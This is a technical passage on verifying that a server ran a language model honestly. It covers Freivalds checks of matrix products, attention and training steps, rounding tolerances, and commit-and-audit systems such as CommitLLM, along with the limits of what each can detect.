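To check S = QKᵀ, the verifier draws a random vector s with n entries and compares Ss with Q(Kᵀs). Computing Kᵀs takes nh multiplications, multiplying the result by Q takes another nh, and computing Ss takes n², for a total of n² + 2nh. For 4,096 tokens this is 17.8 million multiplications, 120 times fewer than the 2.15 billion needed to compute S. To check the second product, O = AV, the verifier draws a random vector r with h entries and compares Or with A(Vr), which takes the same number of multiplications.

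The saving cannot exceed a factor of h, however long the text, because the verifier has to read all n² scores. It also has to apply softmax to them between the two matrix products, computing an exponential for each score. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of the n² entries are empty. Even so, the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B produce 8.6 billion scores for a text of 4,096 tokens. At two bytes each, they take up 17 GB, more than the model's weights.

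The fractions in A are also awkward to encode as whole numbers. If a token draws equally on 4,096 tokens, each fraction is 1/4,096, which becomes 0 when multiplied by 256 and rounded. A finer scale such as 65,536 solves this, but the products with V then have a scale of 2²⁴ and need a larger prime than Slalom's.

Chen and colleagues measured how Slalom's division of labour performs on a language model. Their verifier ran on Intel's newer TDX hardware, which protects a whole virtual machine with up to terabytes of memory, so the enclave's 128 MB limit no longer applied. With Llama 3 8B and prompts of 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, moving the attention tables and computing softmax on the protected processor took much of the time. The two processors also spent long periods waiting for each other.

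Their own system, VeriAttn, leaves softmax to the GPU too. It splits the calculation into a table of exponentials E, the sums of its rows and the product EV, so that everything except the exponentials and a final division is a matrix product. The protected processor checks the products and the exponentials with tests designed for floating-point numbers, while the GPU starts the next block. On four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn processed a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as Slalom's way of splitting the work and 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as the protected processor alone.

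### Checking attention for one new token

During decoding, attention computes one new row at a time. The server multiplies the new token's query q, a vector with h entries, by the keys of all t tokens so far, which takes th multiplications. A verifier that drew a new random vector for each token would have to combine all t stored keys again, which also takes th multiplications.

Instead, the verifier can keep a running combination of the keys. When token i arrives with its key k_i, the verifier draws a secret random number s_i and adds s_i k_i to a total u. This takes h multiplications per token. After t tokens,

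u = s_1 k_1 + s_2 k_2 + … + s_t k_t.

If the server's scores c_1, …, c_t are correct, then c_i = k_i · q for every i, and therefore

s_1 c_1 + … + s_t c_t = u · q.

The left side takes t multiplications and the right side takes h. Including the update of u, the check takes t + 2h, compared with th to compute the scores. If any score is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/|S|, by the same argument as for fixed weights. The same s_i are used for the rest of the text, so the provider must not learn them.

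The verifier checks the second product in a similar way. The server returns an output o and claims it is the sum of the stored value vectors v_1, …, v_t weighted by a_1, …, a_t. The verifier keeps a secret random vector r with h entries and, when each token i arrives, stores the number w_i = v_i · r. It then checks that o · r = a_1 w_1 + … + a_t w_t. This again takes t + 2h multiplications, including the h needed to compute w_t for the new token.

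At 4,096 tokens, the two checks take 8,704 multiplications per head instead of about a million. The verifier also needs less memory, because it stores s_i and w_i for each token instead of a key and a value with 128 entries each. Using two independent checks, as in Slalom, doubles this storage.

But the server has to send the attention scores, which it would not ordinarily do. For one new token of Llama 3.1 8B at this length, that is 4.2 million numbers, and the verifier still has to compute 4.2 million exponentials. If the verifier already holds the keys and values, it may prefer to compute attention directly and avoid the traffic.

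Chen and colleagues found that this can save time even when the GPU is in the same machine. Decoding is limited by how fast a processor can read the stored keys and values, and in their example the GPU does arithmetic about 120 times as fast as a server processor but reads memory only about 8 times as fast. Once the keys and values outgrow the GPU's memory, Slalom's method must move the excess from protected memory to the GPU for every new token. In their test with 10,000 output tokens, VeriAttn, which computes part of the attention on the protected processor, was 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast as Slalom's method but only 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the protected processor alone, so Slalom's method was slower than using no GPU.

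### Maverick: checking a remote server

Maverick, which Merbaum and colleagues published in September 2026, extends the chain to a verifier connected over the internet. Slalom's back-and-forth would be too slow there, because a 10-millisecond round trip for each of Qwen3-32B's 257 products would add 2.6 seconds of waiting per token.

In Maverick, the server therefore runs the entire model, including the non-linear steps. Along with each token, it sends the result of every product with a weight matrix. The customer's computer starts from the token it knows and uses these results to recompute the non-linear steps and attention, which gives it the input to each product. It then checks each product with a secret vector and confirms that the server picked the token with the highest score. The same procedure works for random sampling if the two sides share a sampling seed. The customer does not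 have to send the server anything after the prompt.

This works only if both computers get identical results from the non-linear steps, although one is a data-centre GPU and the other may be a laptop. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic guarantees the same rounded result on every machine for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, but not for exponentials. Merbaum and colleagues built every non-linear step from these five operations and fixed their order. An honest server's results then match the replay exactly, so the check needs no tolerance.

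The program computes the products in whole numbers modulo a 31-bit prime, 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1. The weights have 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row of the matrix. To scale the activations, the program finds the largest sum of absolute weights in any row and picks a scale at which no possible input can push a result past half the prime. This guarantees that values stay in range, whereas Slalom relied on observing that they did. Even if all 4,096 weights in a row had the maximum value of 127, the activations would still have about 1,900 steps on each side of zero. The program converts each result back to floating point before the next non-linear step, so the numbers do not grow from layer to layer.

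Merbaum and colleagues measured the loss of quality using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04% for the two Qwen models they tested and 0.2% for Llama 4.

The tests used two customer machines, a laptop without a separate graphics card and a desktop with a 16 GB one, both on a 1 gigabit connection. Neither has enough memory to run Qwen3-32B well. With llama.cpp, a standard program for running models locally, a 128-token answer took close to an hour on the laptop and about ten minutes on the desktop. With Maverick, the laptop received and checked 8 tokens a second and the desktop 18. With the much larger Llama 4, which does not run on either machine, the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens a second and the desktop 24 to 33. FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 GPU to prove a single next token of the same model after a 1,024-token prompt.

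The main drawback is the data traffic. For Qwen3-32B, the server sends 13.8 MB per token, even after compressing each number to about 2.9 bytes. A 128-token answer takes 1.8 GB, for a few hundred bytes of text. Prompts also delay the answer, because the laptop needs the results for every prompt token before it can check the first token of the answer. At the same rate, a 4,096-token prompt would take 56 GB, or about seven and a half minutes on this connection. The laptop still got its first token about twice as fast as with llama.cpp, but few people would wait that long for a chat reply. The provider would also need a lot of bandwidth, since a server that generates 1,000 tokens a second across all its customers would have to send 13.8 GB a second.

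A small graphics card reduces the traffic. The desktop held 71 of the 256 matrices in Qwen3-32B's layers and computed their products itself, which cut the traffic to 7.1 MB per token. It also processed the prompt without the server's help by loading the weights from disk one layer at a time. This is fast enough because the desktop reads the weights only once for all the prompt's tokens, and the desktop produced the first token 7 to 11 times as fast as llama.cpp. Llama 4 needs less traffic than Qwen3-32B despite its size, because each token passes through only a few of its experts.

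The server does no extra computation for the checks, but it has to run Maverick's version of the model, so an honest provider that serves in floating point would fail these checks too. Postponing the checks to the end of the answer sped up generation on the laptop by only 6 to 7%, and only after prompts of 2,048 tokens or more, when the laptop's own computation began to limit the speed. Attention is the part of that computation that grows with the length of the text.

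Slalom and Maverick can also hide the input from the machine that does the multiplication. The verifier adds a random mask to x before sending it, then subtracts the product of W and the mask from the answer. Masking brings back the round trip for every product, so Merbaum and colleagues recommend it only within a data centre, where a trusted GPU could pass work to untrusted ones.

### Checking a training step

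Training repeats one step many times. The network processes a batch of examples in a forward pass, and a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are. A backward pass then computes gradients, which show how the loss would change with each weight, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

The backward pass consists of matrix products too. Suppose a layer computes Y = XW, and let G_Y be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. Then the gradient for the weights is G_W = XᵀG_Y, and the layer passes the gradient G_X = G_Y Wᵀ back to the previous layer. A verifier can run a Freivalds check on each of the three products.

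Precomputation no longer helps, because W changes after every step. The verifier has to multiply the new W by its random vector each time, so it saves work only if X has many rows. If X has b rows and W has d rows and columns, computing the three products takes 3bd² multiplications and checking them takes 3d² + 6bd. With d = 4,096 and one row, the check saves no work. With 32 rows it takes about 31 times fewer multiplications, and with 4,096 rows about 1,365 times fewer. In a language model every token is a row, so a batch of eight texts with 512 tokens each has 4,096 rows.

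Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem and named three obstacles. First, the size of the weights changes a lot during training, which a number format with a fixed scale handles badly. At Slalom's scale of 256, the encoding would round any weight change smaller than about 0.002 to zero. Second, the precomputed vectors depend on the weights W and expire when W changes. They suggested using very large batches that the verifier can check together. Third, privacy is harder to protect. The masks that hide the input also depend on W and would expire after each batch, and Slalom does not hide the weights from the GPU, though someone training a private model may want them hidden.

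*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) avoids much of the work by checking only some of the training steps. The enclave picks the examples for each batch and supplies any randomness. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns the gradients, and the enclave updates the weights itself, which takes little work by comparison. The enclave secretly selects random steps and saves what it needs to check them later, so the GPU does not have to wait. To check a step, the enclave recomputes both passes from the saved weights, but uses Freivalds checks in place of the matrix products. On VGG networks, checking this way was at most about twice as fast as recomputing the products in full, a much smaller speedup than expected from the operation counts.

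Random selection catches a provider that often cheats. If one step in a hundred is false, the chance that 688 randomly chosen steps include no false ones is about 0.1%, however long the training lasts. But random selection would probably miss a single false step, which could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input.

In GOAT, the enclave therefore clips the gradients to a narrow range before it updates the weights. One false step can then move the weights only slightly, so an attacker has to falsify many. In experiments on traffic signs and handwritten digits, networks trained this way could still reach 95% accuracy. Attackers could plant backdoors that worked at least 85% of the time, but this took so many false steps that the enclave would catch them with 99.9% probability. That probability is based on the backdoor attacks known in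 2020, so it does not establish a soundness error, and an attack that needs fewer false steps would be less likely to be caught. Training was 2 to 20 times as fast as in the enclave alone.

Other systems also check randomly selected steps, but without Freivalds' method. *VeriML* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) checks them with cryptographic proofs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system for differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. A trusted processor generates the noise and updates the weights. It also recomputes all or part of the gradients for a hidden random selection of steps. The GPU works in ordinary floating point, so the processor accepts small mismatches, but it ends training if one exceeds its tolerance.

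## Setting a tolerance when the matrix products are rounded

Most servers compute in floating point, and an honest provider who does so will usually fail an exact Freivalds check. Take the weight matrix from the earlier example, with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input x = (51, 71). The exact output is (315, 335). Since bf16 has only even numbers in this range, the server rounds the output to (316, 336). The verifier uses s = (10, 3) and Ws = (23, 42) as before, but without a modulus:

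- x · Ws = 51×23 + 71×42 = 4,155
- y · s = 316×10 + 336×3 = 4,168

The verifier rejects the answer even though no other bf16 answer is more accurate. Kernels that always add in the same order do not solve this, because they only make repeated runs of the same computation agree, and the verifier does a different computation.

The residual is the difference between the two results, which is 13 here. Rounding changes each entry by at most 1 in this example, so an honest answer has a residual of at most 10 + 3 = 13. A verifier with a tolerance of 13 therefore accepts every honest answer. It also accepts (318, 326), whose second entry is off by 9, because the errors nearly cancel and leave a residual of 3.

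A tolerance does not work if the verifier does the check modulo a prime with large random numbers. An error of 1, multiplied by a random number below the prime, can leave any remainder, so the verifier cannot tell small errors from large ones. The verifier must therefore either require the provider to compute in whole numbers and test for equality, or do the check in real numbers and accept small residuals.

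### Computing in whole numbers

The check needs no tolerance with whole numbers, but rounding the weights and activations beforehand reduces accuracy. In Slalom, image networks lost at most half a percentage point. *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”? (2024)* reports, from more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 language models, that well-tuned versions with 8-bit whole-number weights and activations lost 1 to 3% in accuracy. Maverick's developers reported a smaller loss with 8-bit weights and finer activations, but they measured perplexity, so the figures are not directly comparable.

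The same evaluations found almost no loss with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and a small loss with 4-bit weights and 16-bit floating-point activations. Neither format makes the check exact, because sums of floating-point numbers can still be rounded.

Many chips can multiply and add 8-bit whole numbers quickly. The product of two such numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of over 131,000 products, far more than any layer of Llama 3.1 8B needs. Cai (2025), in *Optimize Llama.cpp with Arm I8MM instruction*, describes a processor instruction that multiplies small matrices of 8-bit numbers and adds up the results. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving language models, now supports 8-bit weights and activations on Arm server processors. *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B with Per-Channel* (2024) notes that circuits for 8-bit whole numbers are available and fast,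 whereas many chips lack circuits that multiply 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations.

Providers nevertheless have a reason to prefer floating point. According to Neural Magic's *vLLM Brings FP8 Inference to the Open-Source Community* (2024), Nvidia's H100 and L40S also have special circuits for FP8, so a provider can get 8-bit speed without the loss in accuracy.

### How large an honest error can be

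To set a tolerance, the verifier needs to know how far rounding can move an honest result. The unit roundoff u of a number format is the largest relative error that rounding to the nearest number in that format can cause. When a computer adds or multiplies two numbers, it gets the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is between −u and u.

Now consider one entry of a matrix product, the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ. Each product picks up one factor (1 + δ) when the computer rounds it. Each addition then multiplies everything added so far by another such factor. There are n − 1 additions, so no term picks up more than n factors in total. If nu is below 1, n such factors multiply to a number that differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu). Therefore

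|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|x₁w₁| + |x₂w₂| + … + |xₙwₙ|).

The argument holds for any order of addition, so the verifier does not need to know which order the provider's machine used. This is useful for software such as Mesh-LLM, which connects computers into a shared network to run language models and picks a suitable backend for each computer.

The bound grows in proportion to n and shrinks as u shrinks. The table uses the values of u from *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions*.

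| Format | u | nu for n = 1,024 | nu for n = 4,096 | nu for n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.0039 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| fp16 | 0.00049 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| fp32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006 | 0.00024 | 0.00098 |
| fp64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |

Once nu reaches 1, the bound allows any result. This would happen with 256 terms if a GPU kept its running totals in bf16. GPUs usually add in fp32 and round once to bf16 at the end, so the error of an entry y is at most the fp32 bound plus 0.0039 × |y| for the final rounding.

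Actual errors are much smaller than the bound because roundings up and down mostly cancel. Veit multiplied random matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in fp32 and compared the results with an fp64 reference. On both the MI300X and the H100, the largest error was about 0.005 and the average about 0.0002. The bound for these products is about 10, or 2,000 times the largest error. A typical entry is about 128, and rounding an entry slightly above that to bf16 can move it by as much as 0.5. That is 100 times the largest fp32 error, so nearly all of the noise in bf16 comes from the final rounding.

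### From the bound to a tolerance

If e is the vector of errors in y, the residual equals e · s, apart from the verifier's own rounding error, which is negligible in fp64. To rule out false alarms, the verifier can multiply the error bound for each entry of y by the absolute value of the matching entry of s and sum the products. But this tolerance is far too loose, because it assumes that all 4,096 errors are as large as possible and all push the residual in the same direction.

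*V-ABFT (2026)* proposes a tighter tolerance for detecting hardware faults. It estimates the spread of the residual from the largest, smallest and average values in the matrices. The tolerance was 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error in fp32 and fp64, and 48 to 158 times in bf16. An earlier method's tolerance was 160 to 4,200 times the actual error. In tests on synthetic data and on the weights of real models, including LLaMA-7B, V-ABFT raised no false alarms. However, a dishonest provider, unlike a hardware fault, can deliberately keep its errors below the tolerance.

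A verifier could also measure the residuals of honest runs and set the tolerance just above them. Veit objects that copying a tolerance from the implementation under test is circular, since that implementation passes whatever it computes, but this doesn't apply if the verifier measures on its own trusted machines. Veit would derive tolerances from the number format and the operation, and proposes n × ε × max|x| for a sum of n numbers, where ε is the format's precision. This tolerance is tighter than the proven bound, which can be up to about n times as large, so it could reject an honest machine that adds thousands of positive numbers one after another.

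Tolerances chosen by hand tend to be too loose. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* finds that tests of GPU routines typically set them 10 to 1,000 times above the routine's measured error, so real mistakes pass.

### Choosing the random vector

A random vector of zeros and ones is a poor choice because it misses a single wrong entry half the time, however large the error. A random vector of +1s and −1s always detects a single error, but two equal errors cancel half the time.

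Ji and colleagues draw the entries of s from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product passes only if its errors cancel exactly, which has probability zero because the distribution is continuous.

With a tolerance T, a wrong product can pass, but the probability is easy to calculate. Suppose one row of the claimed product has errors Δ₁, …, Δₙ. The residual Δ₁s₁ + … + Δₙsₙ is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation

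σ = √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²).

This is the length of the error vector. The wrong row passes if the residual lies between −T and T, which has probability 2Φ(T/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (One line of the published proof divides by σ² instead of σ, but the final formula is correct.)

For errors much larger than the tolerance, the chance of passing the check is about 0.8 × T/σ. An error ten times as long as T passes 8% of the time, and one a hundred times as long passes 0.8% of the time. With ten independent vectors, the 8% falls to about one in 100 billion. By contrast, ten vectors of zeros and ones miss a single wrong entry about one time in a thousand, even if it is off by a million.

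The probability also depends only on the length of the error vector, so a provider gains no advantage by concentrating an error of a given length in one entry or spreading it over many. A theorem can therefore still bound the chance that a false claim passes, but only if the claim is wrong by more than a stated amount.

### Errors the check never catches

Veit measured this limit by changing one entry of a correct product and running the check with 20 vectors, 40 times for each size of error. Errors of up to half the tolerance always passed. The check caught 60% of errors equal to the tolerance on the Apple M5, and 82% on both the MI300X and the H100. It caught every error of at least 1.5 times the tolerance. These matrices had no more than 256 rows or columns. Larger ones gave the same pattern on the MI300X and H100, with about half of the errors caught at the tolerance.

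Catching every error in 40 trials is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. Veit also ran the check 500 times on correct products with 4,096 rows and columns and got no false alarms, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That would be far too high for a verifier that runs hundreds of checks per token.

All the detection rates are for fp32. For bf16, Veit measured only the check's overhead. The same three regions should appear in bf16, but the errors that always pass would be larger, because the tolerance has to be larger.

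### How much a provider can hide

Suppose a provider returns a row of 4,096 numbers in bf16, each between 1 and 2 in absolute value. Neighbouring bf16 numbers in this range are 1/128 apart, so rounding changes each entry by at most 1/256, or 0.0039. If the rounding errors are spread evenly over this range, they form a vector of length about 0.144. The verifier uses a standard normal random vector and sets the tolerance at six times this length, or 0.87. An honest row then fails about once in 500 million checks. Llama 3.1 8B has 225 products with weight matrices per token, so a 1,000-token answer needs 225,000 checks, and about one honest answer in 2,250 raises a false alarm.

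The worst-case tolerance would be much looser. Even with a vector of +1s and −1s, it would be 4,096/256 = 16.

The table shows how often a dishonest provider passes when the tolerance is 0.87. The rates are for a provider that adds an error of the same length to every product, on top of the ordinary rounding, and a verifier that draws a new vector for every check.

| Error in a single entry | Same length, spread over all 4,096 entries | Passes one check | Passes 225 checks (one token) | Passes 225,000 checks (1,000 tokens) |
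|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.0019 each | 99.9996% | 99.9% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.0047 each | 99.1% | 12% | almost never |
| 0.87 | 0.014 each | 67% | almost never | almost never |
| 16 | 0.25 each | 4.3% | almost never | almost never |

A provider that wants a reasonable chance of getting a whole answer accepted can change one entry per product by about 0.12, which is 6 to 12% of the entry's value. If it spreads the error over the row instead, it can change each entry by about 0.002, half as much as rounding can.

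A provider who wants to save money, for instance by the aggressive quantisation that *IMMACULATE (2026)* warns of, would have to introduce much larger errors. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is about four times the typical size, rounding them to 8 bits changes each by roughly 0.9% of the typical weight, and rounding to 4 bits by roughly 16%. The outputs change by similar percentages, which gives errors of about 0.014 and 0.25 per entry, as in the last two rows of the table. The check would catch either within one token. Better quantisation methods make smaller errors, but over a few tokens the check would rarely miss even an 8-bit error three times smaller.

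The provider could instead skip the activations closest to zero, since they contribute little to the sums. If the activations also follow a bell curve, it could skip about 1.4% of them before the error reached 0.12. GPUs gain little from skipping scattered numbers, so the provider would have little reason to do this.

The verifier can make errors even harder to hide by averaging the squared residuals over many checks. An error of 0.12 raises this average by about 70%, while the average over 225 honest checks normally varies by only about 9%. The verifier would notice the error after about one token, provided it knows the honest noise level to within a few percent. Reusing the same random vector weakens both tests, because a provider who repeats an error in an entry where s is close to zero will keep passing.

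A provider who wants to change what the model writes has more to gain from small errors. It can choose the direction of the error at each of the 225 products so that the errors build up from layer to layer instead of cancelling, which may swap two tokens with nearly equal logits. Finding the right directions would probably take at least one backward pass through the network, so cheating this way takes more computation than running the model honestly, but someone who wants a particular answer might do it anyway.

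To leave less room for such errors, the verifier can ask for each result before the final rounding to bf16. According to *V-ABFT*, this lets the check detect errors about a thousand times smaller. The verifier then rounds the numbers to bf16 itself, as an honest provider would, and uses them as input to the next step. The provider must send four bytes per number instead of two, which doubles the traffic.

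## Having the provider commit to its records and checking a random part

Checking every layer of every answer produces a lot of traffic, such as Maverick's 13.8 MB per token. A verifier who only wants to know whether a provider cheats regularly can manage with far less, because the provider can keep its activations and show only the parts that the verifier asks for. This procedure, known as commit-and-audit, has five steps:

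1. While serving, the provider records activations.
2. With each answer, it sends a commitment to these records.
3. The verifier picks some token positions and layers at random.
4. The provider opens those parts, which means that it sends the activations together with evidence that they are the ones it committed to.
5. The verifier checks the opened parts, for example with Freivalds checks.

The provider has to commit to its records before it learns which parts the verifier will check, or it could compute only those parts correctly. The verifier also has to choose the parts itself. Some protocols save a round of messages by deriving the choice from the commitment, but then a dishonest provider can change an unimportant record and commit again until the choice falls on parts it computed correctly. If an audit catches a cheat 99% of the time, the provider needs about 100 attempts. Anchuri and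 colleagues report 5.8 milliseconds per commitment for a small language model, and they leave a secure version without the extra round as an open problem.

### A hash tree with four leaves

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Suppose the provider has four records, A, B, C and D. It computes

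h₁ = H(A), h₂ = H(B), h₃ = H(C), h₄ = H(D),

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄),

R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

This is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, with the records as its leaves and R as its root. The provider publishes only R.

When the verifier asks for C, the provider sends C, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the final hash with R, all without seeing A, B or D.

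Suppose the provider shows a different record, C′, in place of C. The verifier's calculation then starts from a hash other than h₃, and it can still end at R only if two different inputs have the same hash at some step. This is true even if the provider also changes h₄ or h₁₂. The provider can't pass off D as C either, because a record's position determines the order in which the verifier combines the hashes.

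An opening from a tree with four leaves contains two hashes. With a million leaves it contains twenty, or 640 bytes, so the evidence is usually much smaller than the activations.

The provider has to store the records because the hash depends on every bit. If it repeated the run later instead, rounding could change an activation slightly, and the hash would no longer match. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers. Storing one such vector per layer at 8 bits per number takes 0.66 MB per token, so a server that generates 1,000 tokens a second would fill 2.4 TB an hour. The verifier therefore has to request its audits soon after the answer.

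### How many requests to check

Suppose a provider cheats on a fraction f of its requests, and the verifier picks requests at random. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − f, so all n picks are honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If every check of a false answer succeeds, the verifier catches the provider with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For 99% confidence, (1 − f)ⁿ must be at most 0.01, which gives

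n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − f), or about 4.6/f.

Catching a provider with 99% probability takes 44 checks if it cheats on 10% of requests, 459 if it cheats on 1%, and 4,603 if it cheats on 0.1%. These numbers do not depend on the total number of requests, as with GOAT's random checks of training steps. Even 4,603 checks would almost certainly miss a single false answer among a million.

If a check catches a false answer only with probability d, fd replaces f in the formula, so a check that catches half of false answers needs about twice as many samples. With the tolerance from the earlier bf16 example, a check also fails about one honest answer in 2,250, so 4,603 checks of an honest provider would produce about two failures. A verifier who uses such a tolerance can't treat one failure as proof of cheating.

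Sampling can also make slow checks practical. Solberg's cryptographic proofs take about 90 times as long as ordinary 8-bit serving, but proving one request in a thousand adds only 9% to the provider's total work. *IMMACULATE* applies this idea to providers who want to keep their weights secret. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model. For each answer, it records the logits used to choose each token or expert, about 1 KB per token, and sends the user a commitment to them. Auditors send requests that look like any other customer's. They identify themselves only after they have the answer, then immediately demand a proof.

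Anchuri and colleagues point out that even rare audits can deter a provider who faces a penalty. If a cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per request and the verifier audits one request in a thousand, cheating loses money once the penalty exceeds one dollar, assuming audits always catch it. This argument does not apply to a provider who cheats for reasons other than money.

### CommitLLM

*CommitLLM* applies commit-and-audit to open-weight language models. The software company LambdaClass developed it with the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (2026), which announced it in April.

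The verifier first builds a key from the public weights. The key contains the root of a hash tree over the weights, the settings needed to repeat the computation, and secret Freivalds vectors for eight types of weight matrix: four in attention, three in the feed-forward block, and the one that produces the final scores.

The provider serves requests on its GPUs as usual, without special kernels. It records some of the intermediate values as it goes and returns a short receipt with the answer. The receipt commits the provider to the recorded activations, the KV cache, the server's configuration, the prompt, the randomness used for sampling and the number of tokens.

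In an audit, the verifier names token positions and a range of layers. The provider opens them, and the verifier does the following on an ordinary processor:

- It confirms that the computation started from the right token, using a hash-tree proof for the table that turns tokens into vectors.
- It runs a Freivalds check on each opened product with a weight matrix.
- It recomputes exactly the conversions to and from 8 bits, and the non-linear steps that the system supports.
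- It checks where the keys and values of earlier tokens came from.
- It recomputes attention and compares the result with the committed one, within a tolerance.
- It recomputes the final scores for the last token, and confirms that the sampling rule and the recorded randomness lead to the token in the answer.

CommitLLM uses models with 8-bit weights and activations so that the Freivalds checks are exact. Unlike Maverick and FlashProve, it doesn't require the provider to run a special version of the model, because standard servers already support this format. However, providers that serve models in floating point can't use it.

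Attention still runs in 16-bit floating point, so the verifier can check it only approximately. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with texts of more than 1,000 tokens, LambdaClass found that more than 99.8% of the recomputed values were within one step of the 8-bit scale, which has 256 steps. The largest differences were 8 and 9 steps. A tolerance of 9 steps for every value would let a provider alter each one by up to 7% of the largest value the scale can hold. Requiring nearly all values to match within one step would leave much less room for alteration.

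For Llama 3.1 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes 1.3 milliseconds of processor time per token, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. Routine audits of one token in each of 459 requests take 0.6 seconds in total.

The provider's overhead is larger. Recording slows generation by 12 to 14%, but this figure excludes computing the commitment and finishing the receipt, which LambdaClass measures separately and describes as a larger overhead. The prototype does this work before the server moves on, although a production system could postpone it. The other main overheads are memory for the records and network traffic during audits. For example, a verifier checking Llama 3.1 70B needs about 8.4 million stored key and value entries per layer to recompute attention for a token 4,096 positions into a text.

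These measurements come from the developers of an unfinished prototype. They have reported how closely recomputed attention matches on the two smaller models, but not on the 70-billion-parameter model used for the processor timings. The audit rejects any answer produced with a feature that the verifier can't recompute, so honest providers would have to avoid such features.

### Three other designs

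Anchuri and colleagues open random paths through the network. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hash tree with a polynomial commitment, and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a network of verifiers rerun each answer. The table compares their reported overheads with CommitLLM's.

| Design | Provider's extra work | Verifier's work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
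| CommitLLM | 12–14% during generation, plus the commitment | 1.3 ms per token for ten layers, no GPU | The Freivalds vectors stay secret |
| Anchuri and colleagues | 5.8 ms to commit for Llama 2 7B | 12.4 ms and 3.4 MB of data, no GPU | A cheat changes activations in many places |
| Baser and colleagues | 98.6 ms for Llama 2 13B, 0.97% of the run | 12 ms, no GPU | A trusted party does the setup, and the samples include an error |
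| Wang and colleagues | Hashing and signing activations | A full rerun on a GPU, put at 1% of the original cost | Most verifiers in the network are honest |

Suppose a provider runs model B instead of model A and truthfully commits to B's activations. If the output differs from A's, at least one activation does not follow from the ones before it according to A's weights. But a small random sample is likely to find a failure only if many activations fail this way.

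Anchuri and colleagues call this assumption trace separation. It holds if two models whose outputs differ by more than some amount also have activations that differ by more than some amount, except with probability ε_sep. If a test accepts activations that far apart with probability at most ε_tst, a provider who runs another model passes with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst. The theorem is simple, but it is difficult to show that the two probabilities are small, and the evidence that they are comes from experiments.

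The test starts at a random output value. The provider opens it and all the activations in the previous layer that feed into it, and the verifier recomputes the value using the correct weights. The verifier then picks one of the opened activations at random and repeats the step until the test reaches the input. A single check at a random place in the network works badly because the two models differ mostly in the late layers, so an early check would usually pass. A path from output to input always includes the late layers, and it ends at values the provider can't change.

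The 3.4 MB of data contains one row of activations from each of 192 recorded matrices, plus the weights needed to check those rows. The weights are included because the verifier in this design stores only a commitment to the model. On the same computer, the cryptographic system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, but the proof was only 183 KB.

To test trace separation, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, whose weights differ by about 5%. Across 25 texts, the average difference between the two models' activations rose from about 0.01 in the first block to 0.27 in the last. They also used gradient descent to try to forge activations for ten-token texts. None of about 3.5 million sampled paths came closer than 0.37 to the true activations.

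But these numbers don't measure exactly what the verifier tests. The researchers put both models' activations through A's weights and reported how far apart the results were. The verifier has only the provider's activations, and tests whether each one follows from the previous layer. False activations can be far from the true ones and still be consistent with each other almost everywhere. The experiments also don't settle whether the test catches 8-bit rounding, which changes the weights by much less than 5%.

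A provider can evade the test by running the correct model and then raising one logit to change the output token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the altered logit, and the verifier would need about 147,000 paths to find it with 99% confidence. A Freivalds check of the final matrix product would catch it almost every time. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that one path can't detect a change to a single value with a probability above 1/N, where N is the width of the widest layer. They claim protection only against providers who substitute another model.

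Another version is for a customer who uses two providers, at least one of them honest. If their answers differ, the customer uses binary search to find the first step where their records disagree, then recomputes only that step. The search takes few rounds even for a large model, but two honest providers would have to produce identical activations, or it could end at a rounding difference.

Baser and colleagues arrange activations in a multidimensional grid and find a polynomial that passes through all of them. They commit to the activations by publishing an encrypted form of the polynomial's value at a secret point. An opening consists of a few short values, no matter how many activations the commitment covers. A tree of such commitments can cover a whole conversation. A trusted party generates the secret point and must destroy it after the setup, because anyone who knows it can forge openings.

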